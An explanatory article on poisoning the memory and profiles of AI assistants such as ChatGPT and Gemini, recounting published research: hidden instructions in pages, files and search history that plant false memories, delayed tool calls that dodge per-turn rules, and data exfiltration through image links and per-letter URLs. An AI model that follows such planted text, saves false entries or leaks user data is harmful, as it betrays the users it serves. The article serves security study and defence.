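# Attacks on personalised AI assistants through poisoned memory and injected user profiles

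## How assistants remember their users and how that memory can be attacked

A personalised AI assistant is a chatbot that keeps information about its user between conversations and uses it in its answers. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot all offer this in 2026. Someone who mentions a nut allergy in March does not have to mention it again in May. But an outsider who gets a false entry into this memory may steer the assistant's answers weeks later, and users can fill it with false claims about themselves to get help that the assistant would otherwise refuse.

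A personalised assistant uses a language model, which takes in a stretch of text, called its context, and produces more text. Conversations don't change the model, so the assistant relies on the software around it to remember users. That software saves text about the user and puts some of it back into the context in later conversations.

That text takes several forms. Saved memories are short statements, such as "the user is vegetarian". In custom instructions, users describe themselves and how they want the assistant to respond. Some products also summarise past chats or infer interests and habits that the user never stated. The *memory store* is the lasting record an assistant keeps about one user and reads in later conversations. A *user profile* is a description of the user in the model's context, such as a short biography, custom instructions or inferred interests. Much of a profile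 usually comes from the memory store, but a developer or researcher can also give a profile to a model without a memory store.

### What four products keep

ChatGPT can draw on past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, files in the user's library and connected apps such as Gmail, according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, though these vary by plan and region. The older version of the feature keeps an explicit list of items, while the newer one keeps a broader summary and updates it continually. Thurrott, a technology news site, reported the newer version's arrival in June 2026 and said OpenAI calls the background process that curates the summary "dreaming". Users can read and correct the summary, delete saved memories and open a list of sources under some answers. OpenAI warns that the summary may omit details that ChatGPT can still use, and that the list of sources may not show everything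 that shaped a response. The help page describes no way to import memories from another assistant.

Claude stores memories as a set of topics, which it writes during the conversation, either on its own or at the user's request. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, users can open, edit or delete each topic in the settings. Claude does not store subjects such as health, religion and politics unless the user opts in, and it does not store government ID numbers, criminal history, financial account numbers or immigration status even if the user asks. With both ChatGPT and Claude, deleting a conversation does not necessarily delete the memories that came from it, so whatever a suspicious chat added to memory may remain after the user deletes the chat.

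Claude can also import memories from competing assistants. Anthropic's *Import and export your memory from Claude* provides a prompt that the user pastes into the old assistant to get a list of everything it has stored, including standing instructions about how to respond. The user then pastes the answer into Claude, which extracts the key information and saves it as separate entries. Anthropic calls the feature experimental. The requested format includes each memory's date and content but not its source. A false entry planted in the old assistant could be copied into Claude with the rest unless the user noticed it first.

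Gemini users can type facts and preferences into a settings page or ask the assistant to save them during a chat, and they can edit or delete them later, according to Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps*. A label under an answer usually shows when Gemini used this saved information, though Google says the label sometimes appears by mistake. Users can also connect past chats and other Google apps. Gemini can import more than Claude can, because it accepts a ZIP file of up to 5 GB with a full chat history as well as pasted memories, according to Google's *Import from other AI platforms to Gemini Apps*. In April 2026 the import feature was not available in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. Google's *ICYMI*, a post from November 2026, still offers the import.

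The consumer version of Microsoft Copilot remembers details such as the user's name, interests and goals. Microsoft turns this memory on by default where it is available, with filters meant to keep out sensitive subjects. A separate setting adds data from Bing, MSN and the Edge browser, according to Microsoft's privacy guide. Users can ask Copilot for a summary of what it has stored, but anyone checking for tampering this way relies on the assistant's own account of a record that may be wrong. Users can also tell Copilot to forget an item, or delete the whole memory in the settings.

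The workplace version, Microsoft 365 Copilot, keeps saved memories, details inferred from chats and custom instructions in a hidden folder of the employee's mailbox. According to Microsoft's guide for administrators, written while the feature was in preview, administrators can search the saved and inferred memories but cannot restrict what kind of information is stored, and the audit log does not record changes to memory. Microsoft says the employee sees a "Memory updated" notice when Copilot saves something on request. In a notice revised in September 2026, Microsoft (2025) scheduled general release of the chat-history feature to begin in the middle of that month. Microsoft's guides for the two versions do not describe any way to import memories from other assistants.

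### How entries get in and come back out

The *memory writer* is the component that selects which parts of a conversation to keep. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds. In the first, the model that talks to the user saves entries itself by calling a tool, which is a function it can use mid-conversation. In the second, a separate memory manager, such as the program Mem0, processes the conversation and selects what to keep, while the model that talks to the user never accesses the memory store.

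The difference matters for defence because a manager can save a false statement from a document even when the chat model has handled the document correctly and given the user a good answer. A manager also tends to run later, and Pulipaka and colleagues point out that the system has already taken in the hostile text by then. They class ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini as products in which the model writes memories through a tool, though ChatGPT's newer background curation looks closer to a manager.

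Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, look instead at what sets off a write. They study AI agents, which are assistants that carry out tasks with tools, and find four triggers:

- an explicit instruction to save something;
- a standing policy in the system prompt (the developer's instructions to the model), typically to keep whatever seems relevant;
- compaction, when the system condenses a long session because it has reached a size limit or come to an end;
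- the completion of a task that the agent then turns into a reusable procedure.

The text itself determines what the agent stores only in the case of the explicit instruction. In the other three cases, the model selects the content, often under a policy as loose as "save important information". Dash and colleagues also report that agents typically have no checking step between deciding to save something and saving it.

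Assistants read the store back in one of three ways. The simplest is to put every entry into the context of every conversation. Anthropic's older memory system, which a small number of organisations still use, does something similar. It writes a summary of the user's chats, refreshes it every 24 hours and supplies it to each new conversation outside a project. In a system like that, a false entry is always in the context, whatever the user asks about.

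Similarity search is more selective. Software converts each stored entry into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that texts with related meanings get similar lists. It converts the user's new message in the same way and fetches the entries that lie closest. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which for two lists *a* and *b* is

cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (‖*a*‖ ‖*b*‖),

the product of the two lists, entry by entry and summed, divided by their lengths. It equals 1 when the two point in exactly the same direction. Under this scheme a false memory about drinks stays out of a conversation about tax. An attacker can work with that, though, by guessing which questions the user is likely to ask and wording the false memory to lie close to them. Pulipaka and colleagues automated exactly this step, and it requires no access to the victim's store.

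The third way is to have a second model read the entries alongside the new message and forward those it rates as useful to the first model. The second model might leave out an entry that looks irrelevant or strange. But it is also a language model reading text that an attacker may have written, so it can make the same kind of mistake as the first.

### A false preference, step by step

Pulipaka and colleagues put the whole process into two lines. Call the memory store *M*. The user's input *U* has two parts, a request *q* and any attached or linked material *d*, so *U* = (*q*, *d*). The memory writer *W* looks at the input and the existing store and produces new entries, possibly none. After the session the store is

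*M′* = *M* ∪ *W*(*U*, *M*),

that is, the old entries together with the new ones. In a later conversation the user sends a new input *U′*. A retrieval step *R* selects entries from the updated store, and the model *G* generates the answer

*y* = *G*(*U′*, *R*(*U′*, *M′*)).

Their mildest example is a marketing page that plants a preference for a brand of drink. Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarise an article about summer parties. The request *q* is innocent, but the article *d* contains text, perhaps invisible to a human reader, meant to make the assistant save a statement that the user prefers Brand X. If the memory writer saves it, *M′* contains one more entry than *M*. The new entry looks like all the others, and the user still gets a good summary.

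Three weeks later, the same user asks what drinks to buy for a barbecue. The article is no longer in the context, and its publisher has no part in the conversation. But the retrieval step returns the false preference because it is about drinks, and the model recommends Brand X as if the user really preferred it. The answer looks like ordinary personalisation, with no sign of an attack.

A memory-poisoning attack works only if the assistant writes the poisoned entry, later retrieves it, and then acts on it. The overall chance of success is the chance of a write, times the chance of retrieval given a write, times the chance of use given retrieval. If each were one half (an invented figure), the attack would work one time in eight. Measured rates for a stage can be far higher, and they vary a good deal between models. In tests by Pulipaka and colleagues, the write rate reached 99.8% on OpenAI's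 GPT-5.5. A high rate for one stage does not by itself give the risk to a user, because an entry that the assistant never retrieves does no harm.

The formula is a simplification because the symbol ∪ only adds entries, whereas real products also merge, update and discard them. Discarding could help the user by removing a false entry as stale, but merging could blend the false statement into a summary, where the user no longer sees it as a separate item to delete.

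### Why a web page can give orders

In the first step of the example, an article that the user only wanted summarised changed the memory store. Security researchers call this *indirect prompt injection*, in which the assistant follows instructions hidden in material it reads, such as a web page or an email. It is called indirect because the attacker never talks to the assistant, and the user brings in the hostile text without knowing it.

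Ordinary software usually keeps commands and data apart, so a spreadsheet program does not erase a file because a cell contains the words "erase this file". Language models lack this separation. Dash and colleagues explain that a model processes everything as one flat sequence of tokens, the word fragments that models read, and that nothing in this structure separates an instruction from a passage that merely resembles one. They add that when a context combines material from several sources, the model cannot reliably tell which source a given sentence came from. Developers can label the parts of the context and train the model to treat some of them as less trustworthy. This can make the attack fail more often, but it still relies on learned behaviour, and an attacker can keep trying wordings until one works.

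*Memory poisoning* means causing a false fact, preference or instruction to enter a memory store. One way to do this is indirect prompt injection, which need not include anything that reads like a command. A page can present an invented fact in the form the memory writer is meant to extract, and the writer saves it because it has been instructed to keep relevant information. A filter that searches for suspicious instructions will find little to flag in such a page. Poisoning also saves the attacker effort because it needs only one successful write, whereas an ordinary injection must be in the context each time it is to have an effect.

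### An outsider, or the user

In the attacks described so far, an outsider targets the user. Both *Hidden in Memory* and *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* assume that this outsider cannot see the model's internals, read or edit the memory store directly, or take part in the later conversation. The attacker controls only some of the material the assistant reads. The harm can range from a biased shopping tip to *exfiltration*, which means sending the user's data to someone who should not have it. For instance, a planted "preference" could cause the assistant to upload exported files to a particular address.

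The user can also be the attacker. Many assistants answer questions about drug doses or software flaws differently depending on who seems to be asking, and users can describe themselves however they like. *Profile injection* means putting false information about the user in the profile to change how the assistant behaves. It requires no hidden text or technical skill, because the products invite people to write about themselves. For example, Google suggests that Gemini users might save that they are an English teacher, and its help page doesn't describe any check on whether this is true. Google blocks entries that appear to break its terms of service, but a false job title would not look like a violation. Users can just as easily add false information through an import box, because they can edit the text before pasting it.

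Dash and colleagues deliberately exclude attackers who act as users from their study, sensibly, because the defences against them barely overlap with those against outsiders. Showing users what the assistant has stored, announcing each new entry and making deletion easy all help against an outsider. These measures don't stop users who plant false entries themselves, because they already know the entries are false, and the people at risk may be third parties who never see the conversation. Defending against such users requires limiting how far an unverified claim can change what the assistant will do.

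Accurate and harmless memories may also change how a model responds to a dangerous request. Researchers need a baseline to measure these effects, and the natural choice is a *stateless assistant*, which starts every conversation with no information about the user. In the notation above, its answer is *y* = *G*(*U′*), with no retrieval step. A fair comparison keeps the model and the request the same and changes only the information the assistant has about the user.

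A hostile web page can still hijack a stateless assistant for the length of a conversation, and a user can still falsely claim to be a doctor, but neither the hijack nor the lie carries over to the next conversation. ChatGPT's temporary chats are close to stateless. They create no memories, and the user can start them in an "unpersonalized" mode that ignores existing ones. Even there, OpenAI reserves the right to use limited safety-related context in rare, high-risk situations.

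## False memories planted in ChatGPT, 2024 to 2026

When OpenAI introduced memory for ChatGPT in February 2024, the model itself wrote the memories. The programmer Willison (2024) explained in *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* that OpenAI gave the model a tool named "bio", and any text the model sent to this tool appeared in the context of the user's later conversations. The feature was on by default, and by September OpenAI had extended it to free and paying users, according to The Hacker News, a security news site.

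With this design, anyone who could get the model to call the tool could write to the user's memory store. In the spring of 2024, Johann Rehberger, a security researcher who runs the blog Embrace The Red, tested whether a stranger's text could make the model call it.

### Three routes into memory

In Embrace The Red's *ChatGPT*, a post from May 2024, Rehberger tried to plant memories through connected apps, uploaded images and web browsing. ChatGPT could newly open files from Google Drive and Microsoft OneDrive, so he wrote a Google document listing things to remember and referred to it in a chat. ChatGPT saved each bullet point as a separate memory and used them in a new conversation. For a video, he hid the instructions in a longer document, which is closer to what a victim would encounter. An injection could also make ChatGPT delete all its memories.

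Images worked too. If the user asked ChatGPT to analyse a prepared picture, the instructions in it could write memories in the same way.

Planting memories through browsing was harder. ChatGPT fetched Rehberger's web page but did not call the memory tool, and at first he thought OpenAI had added a real control, such as switching off tools once outside text had entered the conversation. Further tests showed that the model had only become less likely to follow instructions from web pages, and two tricks got past this. The first combined a request for a picture with a request to save a memory that the user likes ice cream and cookies, and it worked two or three times. The second was an instruction to act later, when the user typed a certain word. Rehberger had earlier used this method on Google's Gemini, but on ChatGPT it worked only occasionally.

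Embrace The Red's *Automatic Tool Invocation when Browsing with ChatGPT* describes a later attack in which web pages added or deleted memories "close to 100%" of the time, although Rehberger doesn't say how many trials he ran. Another page made ChatGPT draw a picture based on the user's stored memories, which was possible because the page's text and the memories were in the same context.

ChatGPT alerted victims with a "Memory updated" notice above the answer, which they could click to see what had changed. Anyone who missed the notice had to find the false entries in the settings, and Rehberger had managed to create dozens at once.

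He reported the memory writes to OpenAI in May 2024. OpenAI closed the report as a "model safety issue" rather than a security vulnerability. In June he sent a second report, which demonstrated how to steal data using a false memory.

### SpAIware

The second attack combined a false memory with an older flaw. To display an image from the web, an app requests it from the server at the image's address. An address can carry extra text at the end, which the server's owner can read in the logs. ChatGPT formats its answers in Markdown, a simple markup language that can tell the app to load an image. A hostile page could therefore get ChatGPT to write an image address that contained the user's words, and the app would send those words to the attacker as soon as it displayed the answer, without the user clicking on anything.

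Rehberger had told OpenAI about this leak in April 2023. OpenAI released its first fix that December, and he analysed it in Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability*. Before showing an image, the ChatGPT website sent the image's address to a checking service called url_safe on OpenAI's servers, and it did not load the image if the service classed the address as unsafe. OpenAI did not publish the criteria. Rehberger prepared 36 image addresses on his own site, one for each letter and digit. Nine passed, which was enough to leak the word "hi", one letter per image.

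The larger weakness was that the check ran only if the user's app requested it. Each app therefore needed its own version, and the iPhone app had none. The macOS and Android apps that OpenAI released in 2024 had the same gap. OpenAI could have protected all users at once by removing bad addresses on its servers.

Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)* shows the full attack on the macOS app:

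1. **Reading.** The user asks ChatGPT to open a web page or analyse a document that the attacker has prepared.
2. **Memory write.** The text makes ChatGPT save an instruction to send the user's future messages, and its own replies, to the attacker's server inside image addresses.
3. **New chat.** The user starts another conversation, perhaps days later. The software places the saved memories in the context, including the attacker's instruction.
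4. **Leak.** ChatGPT answers the question and adds the image code. The app requests the image without a check, and the attacker's server records the address with the user's data in it.

The image can be invisible, so the user sees a normal answer. Because ChatGPT loaded its saved memories into every new conversation, the leak continued until the user found the entry and deleted it. Rehberger demonstrated the attack on video but reported no success rate. He had to find new wording in July when the original stopped working.

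OpenAI fixed the macOS app in September 2024 with version 1.2024.247, and Rehberger presented the attack at a conference on 20 September. The fix stopped data from leaking through images, but web pages and documents could still write anything to memory, and url_safe still allowed small amounts of data to leak.

Attackers could extract small amounts of personal information even when ChatGPT would open only web addresses that appeared word for word in the user's message. Schwartzman (2024), in *Exfiltration of personal information from ChatGPT via prompt injection*, hid a list of complete addresses, one for each age band, in a long piece of code and had ChatGPT open the one that matched the user. The choice of address revealed the user's age band.

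A choice among *k* addresses reveals at most log₂ *k* bits of information, so Schwartzman's six age bands reveal at most about 2.6 bits. With 36 addresses, one per letter and digit, each request can carry about 5.2 bits, and a series of requests can spell out any text. He also pointed out that memory allows an attack in two stages. If ChatGPT does not yet know the user's age, an attacker can use one injection to tell it to save any hint it comes across, and a second injection a month later to collect the result.

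### Was the false memory a security flaw?

Rehberger wrote that he would like to understand why OpenAI called the memory writes a safety issue, so the case for that label has to be partly inferred. The model used a tool it was permitted to use, on text the user had brought into the chat, and treated instructions in that text as the user's own. Nobody broke into a server or got past a password. Developers can reduce such errors through training, but no single patch removes them. If OpenAI treated every successful wording as a separate vulnerability, it could pay for reports indefinitely without fixing the cause. Users could also see the notice and delete the entry.

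Other organisations turned down similar reports. OpenAI's bug-reporting programme ruled Schwartzman's finding "non applicable". MITRE, which assigns the standard catalogue numbers for software vulnerabilities, told him it could not issue one for a web service that customers do not control. Japan's information-technology agency, IPA, said it could do nothing because OpenAI's terms make users responsible for input and output. MITRE and IPA both objected on grounds of jurisdiction, and neither said the attack was harmless.

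Rehberger replied in Embrace The Red that an outsider can change or erase data in another person's account, and that this damages its integrity. Integrity is one of the three things security engineers conventionally protect, along with confidentiality and availability. He also proposed remedies that do not depend on the model's judgement. ChatGPT could stop calling tools automatically once outside text is in the conversation, and it could ask the user to confirm before it deletes all memories.

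A later attack makes the safety label look even odder. Olejnik, a security researcher, describes how a web page could plant a memory in ChatGPT through Atlas, OpenAI's browser, without deceiving the model. The page sends a forged request in the background, and the browser attaches the cookies that prove the user has logged in. Web developers have long treated such forged requests as security flaws, and the victim ends up with the same false entry as when the model is deceived.

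Rehberger has the stronger argument, because the memory store is a database and OpenAI decides what may write to it. "Model safety" fairly describes the model's mistake, but not that design decision. The classification also seems to have affected what OpenAI repaired. OpenAI closed the leak in the macOS app about three months after the June report but left the memory writes open, and later attacks used them again.

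### Orders that change after the infection

Rehberger reported a further attack to OpenAI in October 2024 and later described it in Embrace The Red's *AI Domination*. The SpAIware memory had held a fixed instruction, but the new one told ChatGPT to fetch instructions from a page on GitHub, the code-hosting site, whenever the user began a conversation. The attacker could therefore plant the memory first and decide later what ChatGPT should do. In the demonstration, the fetched instructions made ChatGPT store false memories that the user was named Neo, lived in the Matrix and was 102 years old. They also told ChatGPT to draw a picture based on these details, which it did.

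The scheme depended on sites that url_safe accepted. GitHub was one, but Rehberger could not read its logs, so he used Microsoft's Azure cloud storage to receive stolen data. Anyone who rents Azure storage can see the requests that arrive there, and url_safe accepted Azure's storage addresses. Among other remedies, he recommended that ChatGPT ask users before saving a memory.

Rehberger showed in Embrace The Red's *Exfiltrating Your ChatGPT Chat History and Memories With Prompt Injection* that some of these gaps were still open in 2025. By then ChatGPT also added material from the user's recent chats to the context of new ones, so an attacker could use a single malicious PDF to steal past conversations without first planting a memory and waiting. He asked OpenAI about the fix several times over a month, received no update and published without the text that made the attack work.

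### HackedGPT and the separate browsing model

The security company Tenable began reporting ChatGPT flaws to OpenAI in December 2024. Its report *HackedGPT*, published in November 2025, describes seven vulnerabilities and techniques. Several bypassed a defence that Rehberger's 2024 posts do not mention.

ChatGPT no longer opened web pages itself. It passed the job to a second model, SearchGPT, which read the page and returned text. SearchGPT had no access to the user's memories or the rest of the conversation, so a hostile page might hijack it but could not make it leak that private data. Tenable illustrated this separation with a harmless memory that the user wanted emojis in every response, which SearchGPT's output did not follow.

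The barrier worked in that direction but failed in the other, because SearchGPT's text went back into the conversation, where ChatGPT read it. Tenable's researchers used a page to instruct SearchGPT to end its summary with instructions for ChatGPT. When the user sent the next message, ChatGPT reread the conversation, found the instructions in what looked like its own earlier answer and followed them. A display bug helped to conceal the instructions, because the website hid any text after the first word on the opening line of a code block, while ChatGPT still read all of it.

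The same handover could make ChatGPT save a memory, and that memory could then make ChatGPT leak data. The separation therefore kept a hijacked SearchGPT from reading the memory store directly, but SearchGPT could still get a new memory saved. To close this gap, OpenAI would have to treat everything SearchGPT returns as no more trustworthy than the web page it read.

Tenable found undemanding ways to reach a victim:

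- An attacker could leave instructions in the comments under a popular article and wait for someone to ask ChatGPT for a summary.
- The researchers also built websites on obscure topics and showed the hostile text only to SearchGPT. A user who asked ChatGPT about such a topic, without naming any site, could set off the attack.
- A link to ChatGPT could contain a ready-made message, which the site submitted as soon as the user clicked, and that message could include an order to save something.

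Tenable's researchers used Bing to get data out of ChatGPT. The url_safe check always approved Bing addresses, including the links in Bing's search results, which forward the visitor to another site. An attacker cannot add text to these links, so the researchers had Bing index one page for each letter of the alphabet and made ChatGPT load the links in the order that spelled out the data. Combined with a planted memory, this leaked private data with every answer in every conversation.

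Tenable showed that each attack was possible but did not measure how often it worked. The evidence is also stronger for GPT-4o than for GPT-5. Tenable did most of its research on ChatGPT 4o, including its demonstration of the planted memory, and confirmed that several of the attacks and vulnerabilities still worked in ChatGPT 5. However, its opening summary places the vulnerabilities in GPT-5 without this qualification, and The Hacker News (2025) attributed all seven findings to both models.

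OpenAI's early responses were slow. According to its advisory *OpenAI ChatGPT “Command Memories” Injection via SearchGPT* (2025), Tenable spent a week working out how to report the memory flaw, because OpenAI kept referring it to a bug-bounty platform that Tenable said it could not use. Tenable delivered the full report on 30 December 2024 and asked for updates six times between January and mid-March. The advisory records no reply to these requests and lists the flaw as unpatched. The Bing bypass was also unpatched when Tenable published *OpenAI ChatGPT url_safe Mechanism Bypass* (2025).

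Tenable reported the ready-made link in April 2025, and OpenAI then restricted automatic submission, using a label that browsers attach to show whether a request came from another site. Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT Prompt Injection via ?q= Parameter in Web Interface* describes the fix. By November 2025, OpenAI had patched some of the seven findings.

### ZombieAgent's standing tasks

Before attacking ChatGPT's memory, another security company, Radware, developed ShadowLeak, which used an email with nearly invisible text to make ChatGPT's Deep Research function send out data from a Gmail inbox. According to ThaiCERT's *“ShadowLeak” Vulnerability Exposes Gmail Data via ChatGPT Deep Research* (2025), Radware reported the attack on 18 June 2025, and OpenAI patched it in early August. Radware's next attack, *ZombieAgent*, added persistence. The researcher Zvika Babo developed it and reported it on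 26 September 2025.

By then OpenAI had put two restrictions on memory. ChatGPT could not use memory in a chat where it had already used a connector (a link to an outside service such as Gmail). It also would not open an attacker's web address that came from memory. The connector rule resembles what Rehberger had asked for in 2024. It restricts the software around the model, which is hard to reconcile with the view that memory writes depend only on model behaviour.

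But the rule applied in only one order. ChatGPT could still read its memory and then use a connector, and a file that the user shared could still write to memory. Babo's file stored two standing tasks in memory. Whenever the user sent a message, ChatGPT was to find an email from the attacker with a particular subject line and follow its instructions. It was also to save to memory anything sensitive that the user shared. The web addresses were in the email, not in the stored tasks, so the other restriction had nothing to block. The attacker could presumably change the instructions by sending a new email. Radware does not explain how ChatGPT could keep saving memories in a chat where it had just opened the mailbox, which the connector rule should have prevented.

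Babo leaked data by extending Schwartzman's method, which relied on a choice among addresses. ChatGPT now refused to add anything to an address, so Babo supplied a complete one for every letter and digit. He also numbered the positions to keep the characters in order. A block of *b* characters needs 26*b* addresses for letters and 10*b* for digits, or 360 for a block of ten, plus those for spaces.

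Babo sent an improved version on 29 September and claimed a success rate of 100%, though Radware does not give the number of attempts. BugCrowd, the platform that handles reports for OpenAI, reproduced the attack the next day. OpenAI fixed it on 16 December, and Radware published its account on 8 January 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data*. Radware does not describe the fix, so it is unclear whether a shared file could still write to memory afterwards.

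### A new rule for web addresses

Later that month, OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explained the company's current defence against leaks. ChatGPT now loads an address automatically only if a separate web crawler, which has no access to users' conversations, has already seen that exact address in public. An address that ChatGPT has just composed from someone's private data will almost certainly be missing from the crawler's index, in which case ChatGPT looks for another source or shows the user a warning. OpenAI considers a list of trusted sites insufficient, partly because a trusted site may forward the visitor elsewhere, as Bing did in Tenable's attack.

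In Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, Rehberger called this a significant improvement. He dated the stronger checks to around August 2025 and said they stopped the attacks he had demonstrated earlier. In principle, an attacker can still spell out data letter by letter. This takes 36 pages that the crawler has indexed, which the owner of a large blog probably already has. Rehberger, who had not tested the feature recently, suggested that ChatGPT should never visit the same address twice in a session. Babo's numbered addresses would get around that because none repeats within a block, but the attacker would first have to get hundreds of pages indexed.

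OpenAI says the rule stops data from leaving unnoticed inside a URL but does not guarantee that a page is free of harmful instructions. A page can still try to write to memory, and Pulipaka and colleagues measured a very high write rate on GPT-5.5, so there is little reason to expect newer models to refuse. Some false memories also cause harm without sending any data out. In one demonstration, Radware altered the medical history in a user's memory store, and ChatGPT gave harmful medical advice based on it.

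## Gemini's saved information and search history as ways in

When Rehberger first planted memories in ChatGPT, OpenAI had no firm rule against using tools in response to a stranger's text. Google already had one for Gemini, which would not use its most sensitive tools in an answer if it had read outside material, such as an email, for that answer. Rehberger got around the rule by delaying the tool use until the user's next message. Tenable later reached Gemini through the user's search history, without using the memory tool.

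### A rule that lasted one turn

Rehberger came across Google's rule in November 2023, when Gemini was still called Bard. He writes in Embrace The Red's *Google Gemini* that instructions in an image could make the chatbot call extensions (Google's name for its tools) that looked up flights, hotels or YouTube videos, but not the Workspace extension, which opens the user's email and documents.

The rule deals with the confused deputy problem, in which a program uses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. The sender of an email cannot open the recipient's files, but Gemini can, and it may follow an instruction in the email to do so. Rehberger saw two reasons for Google's caution. An attacker might find a way to get the documents out of the chat, and Google might later add tools that could write or post things as well as read them.

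But the rule covered only a single turn, meaning one message from the user and Gemini's answer to it. The email stayed in the context, and in the next turn Gemini could use all its tools again. Rehberger wrote an email with instructions for Gemini to follow when the user sent the next message, whatever it asked. When he had Gemini read the email and then sent another message, Gemini searched his Drive for a document about cats and displayed the text.

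This is *delayed tool invocation*, in which hostile text makes an assistant use a tool in a later turn, when the user's own message appears to have triggered it. Rehberger reported it to Google that November. He thought the harm was limited for the time being because Google had already closed a leak through images, but he warned that a tool with write access, which Gemini's memory later became, would make it much worse.

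### A memory write that waits for a reply

At first only subscribers to Gemini Advanced, the paid version, could use saved information, so Rehberger bought a month's subscription in the autumn of 2024. In *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation*, a February 2025 post on Embrace The Red, he reports that the old rule seemed to cover the memory tool too, but that the old way around it still worked.

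His test document was about Albert Einstein, with hidden instructions at the start. When he asked for a summary, those instructions made Gemini include an offer to tell the user more about Einstein and an order to save certain facts if the user replied "yes", "sure" or "no". Gemini saved nothing in this turn, so the rule had nothing to block. Once the user replied to the offer, even to decline it, Gemini called the memory tool as though the user had asked it to.

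Gemini stored that the user was nicknamed Wunderwuzzi, was 102 years old, liked ice cream and cookies, and thought the earth was flat. Rehberger then asked Gemini how old he was to show that it would use the false entries. He demonstrated the attack on video but gave no success rate.

Users could notice the attack because the summary included the instruction to save the facts, though Rehberger expects such text to become harder to spot in long answers. Gemini also displayed a clear notice when it used the memory tool, with a link to the page of saved information, but by then it had already saved the facts.

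Rehberger reported the attack in December 2024. He says Google assessed it as an abuse-related risk with low likelihood and low impact, but left open the possibility of fixing it later. The low likelihood rating has some merit because the victim has to open the attacker's document and then continue the same conversation. Rehberger replied that getting someone to continue a chat is probably not very difficult, and a trigger that accepts both "yes" and "no" makes it easier. The low impact rating is harder to defend. A stored preference for cookies would have little impact, but an attacker could try to store a false allergy in the same way.

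### Searches the user never made

Saved information is what somebody has asked Gemini to store, whereas a search history grows without any such request. In March 2025, Google began letting Gemini use that history. *Gemini gets personal, with tailored help from your Google apps* (Citron, 2025) presented this as an experiment that users had to select from a menu and permit. Gemini then assessed for each prompt whether past searches would improve its answer. A banner let users disconnect their search history, and Gemini could show whether it had used saved information, past chats or searches.

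Tenable reported a flaw in the feature about three weeks after the launch. Any website can send a visitor's browser to another address, including a Google search. Tenable's researchers built a page that started a search and stopped the browser after Google had logged the query but before the results loaded. The page could do this several times in one visit. Tenable's *The Trifecta* sometimes refers to the browser's history, but the company's advisory, *Gemini Search Personalization Model*, specifies that the queries went into the victim's Google Search history. Gemini then treated them as the victim's own searches.

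The planted queries were sentences addressed to Gemini. Gemini did not process queries that were too long or contained certain characters, so the researchers spread their instructions over several searches. Planting many searches made the attack much more reliable when the victim already had a large search history.

The queries combined into an instruction for Gemini to answer a simple greeting with a link whose address contained the user's saved information. If the user clicked the link, the data went to the attacker's server. Tenable lists the user's name, location, preferences and past activities among the data at risk. As in Rehberger's attack, an everyday word from the user was the trigger, but here it led Gemini to release true information rather than store false information.

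The need for a click made the theft less certain. A second flaw, which Tenable describes in Tenable's *Gemini Browsing Tool*, removed that obstacle, because an injected instruction could make Gemini open a web address containing the saved information. Gemini refused the researchers' first attempt as suspicious. They then saw in its "Show thinking" display how it phrased its own browsing requests, copied the form, and received a test user's data on their server. Tenable says that this flaw and a successful injection together gave it a reliable route to the data, but it reports no success rate. (The remaining flaw of the three affected an assistant for Google's cloud customers and did not involve a user profile.)

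Google classified the search-history flaw as an abuse risk, the same broad category as Rehberger's false memories, but took it more seriously. It paid Tenable a bounty within a week of the report. Google was still working on a fix on 10 July 2025. When Tenable published its advisory on 25 July, 16 weeks after the report, Google had withdrawn the vulnerable model and was strengthening its search personalisation. Google also stopped the browsing tool from leaking data during an indirect prompt injection.

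These changes affect how Gemini reads the search history and what it can send out. Tenable does not report any change to how Google Search records queries, so a website may still have been able to add false searches after the fix. Those searches could make Gemini's responses reflect interests the person doesn't have, even if Gemini followed none of the instructions in them.

### An older way to corrupt a profile

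Websites could tamper with personalisation long before chatbots used it. *Take This Personally*, a 2013 paper by Xing, Meng and colleagues, described "pollution attacks" on YouTube, Amazon and Google Search. The attacker works out how a service uses someone's history, selects videos, searches or products that would shift its recommendations, and uses a web page to send false clicks from the visitor's browser, which the service records as the visitor's own.

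On YouTube, the researchers tried to promote videos from 100 existing channels, using new accounts with no viewing history. They polluted the accounts and then viewed 114 videos for each channel. The promoted videos appeared among the suggestions every time and filled both places YouTube reserved for personalised recommendations. New accounts are the easiest case because they have no real history to compete with the false one. Tenable faced that competition with active users and had to flood their histories.

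Xing and colleagues argued that only the service could prevent these attacks. Browsers normally isolate websites from each other, but a company that records people's activity on other sites connects them itself. The 2013 attacks could change which videos, products or websites a person saw. By 2025, a language model was reading the history, so the same kind of false record could also contain instructions for the model.

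Tenable's attack is also much harder for the user to find. Rehberger had to trigger the memory writer, which produced a notice and left a few readable statements on a page made for checking them. Tenable's attack didn't involve the memory writer, because Google Search logged the queries automatically. A user who suspected tampering and opened the saved-information page would find nothing wrong, because the false entries were in the search history, which the user didn't write as a self-description and probably seldom reads through.

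### Would asking the user have stopped the attacks?

As with ChatGPT, Rehberger wanted Gemini to ask the user before saving a memory, and before any sensitive tool call once outside text had entered the conversation, even if several turns had passed. Google already used confirmation for some actions. Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) describes a user asking Gemini to delete Saturday's calendar events, and Gemini listing the events and waiting for approval. Google does not say there whether saving a memory requires the same step.

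An approval request that displayed the exact entry would probably have stopped the Einstein attack, because few users would approve an entry saying they were 102 years old. They might still approve a false preference for a brand of drink, especially if they approved such requests out of habit.

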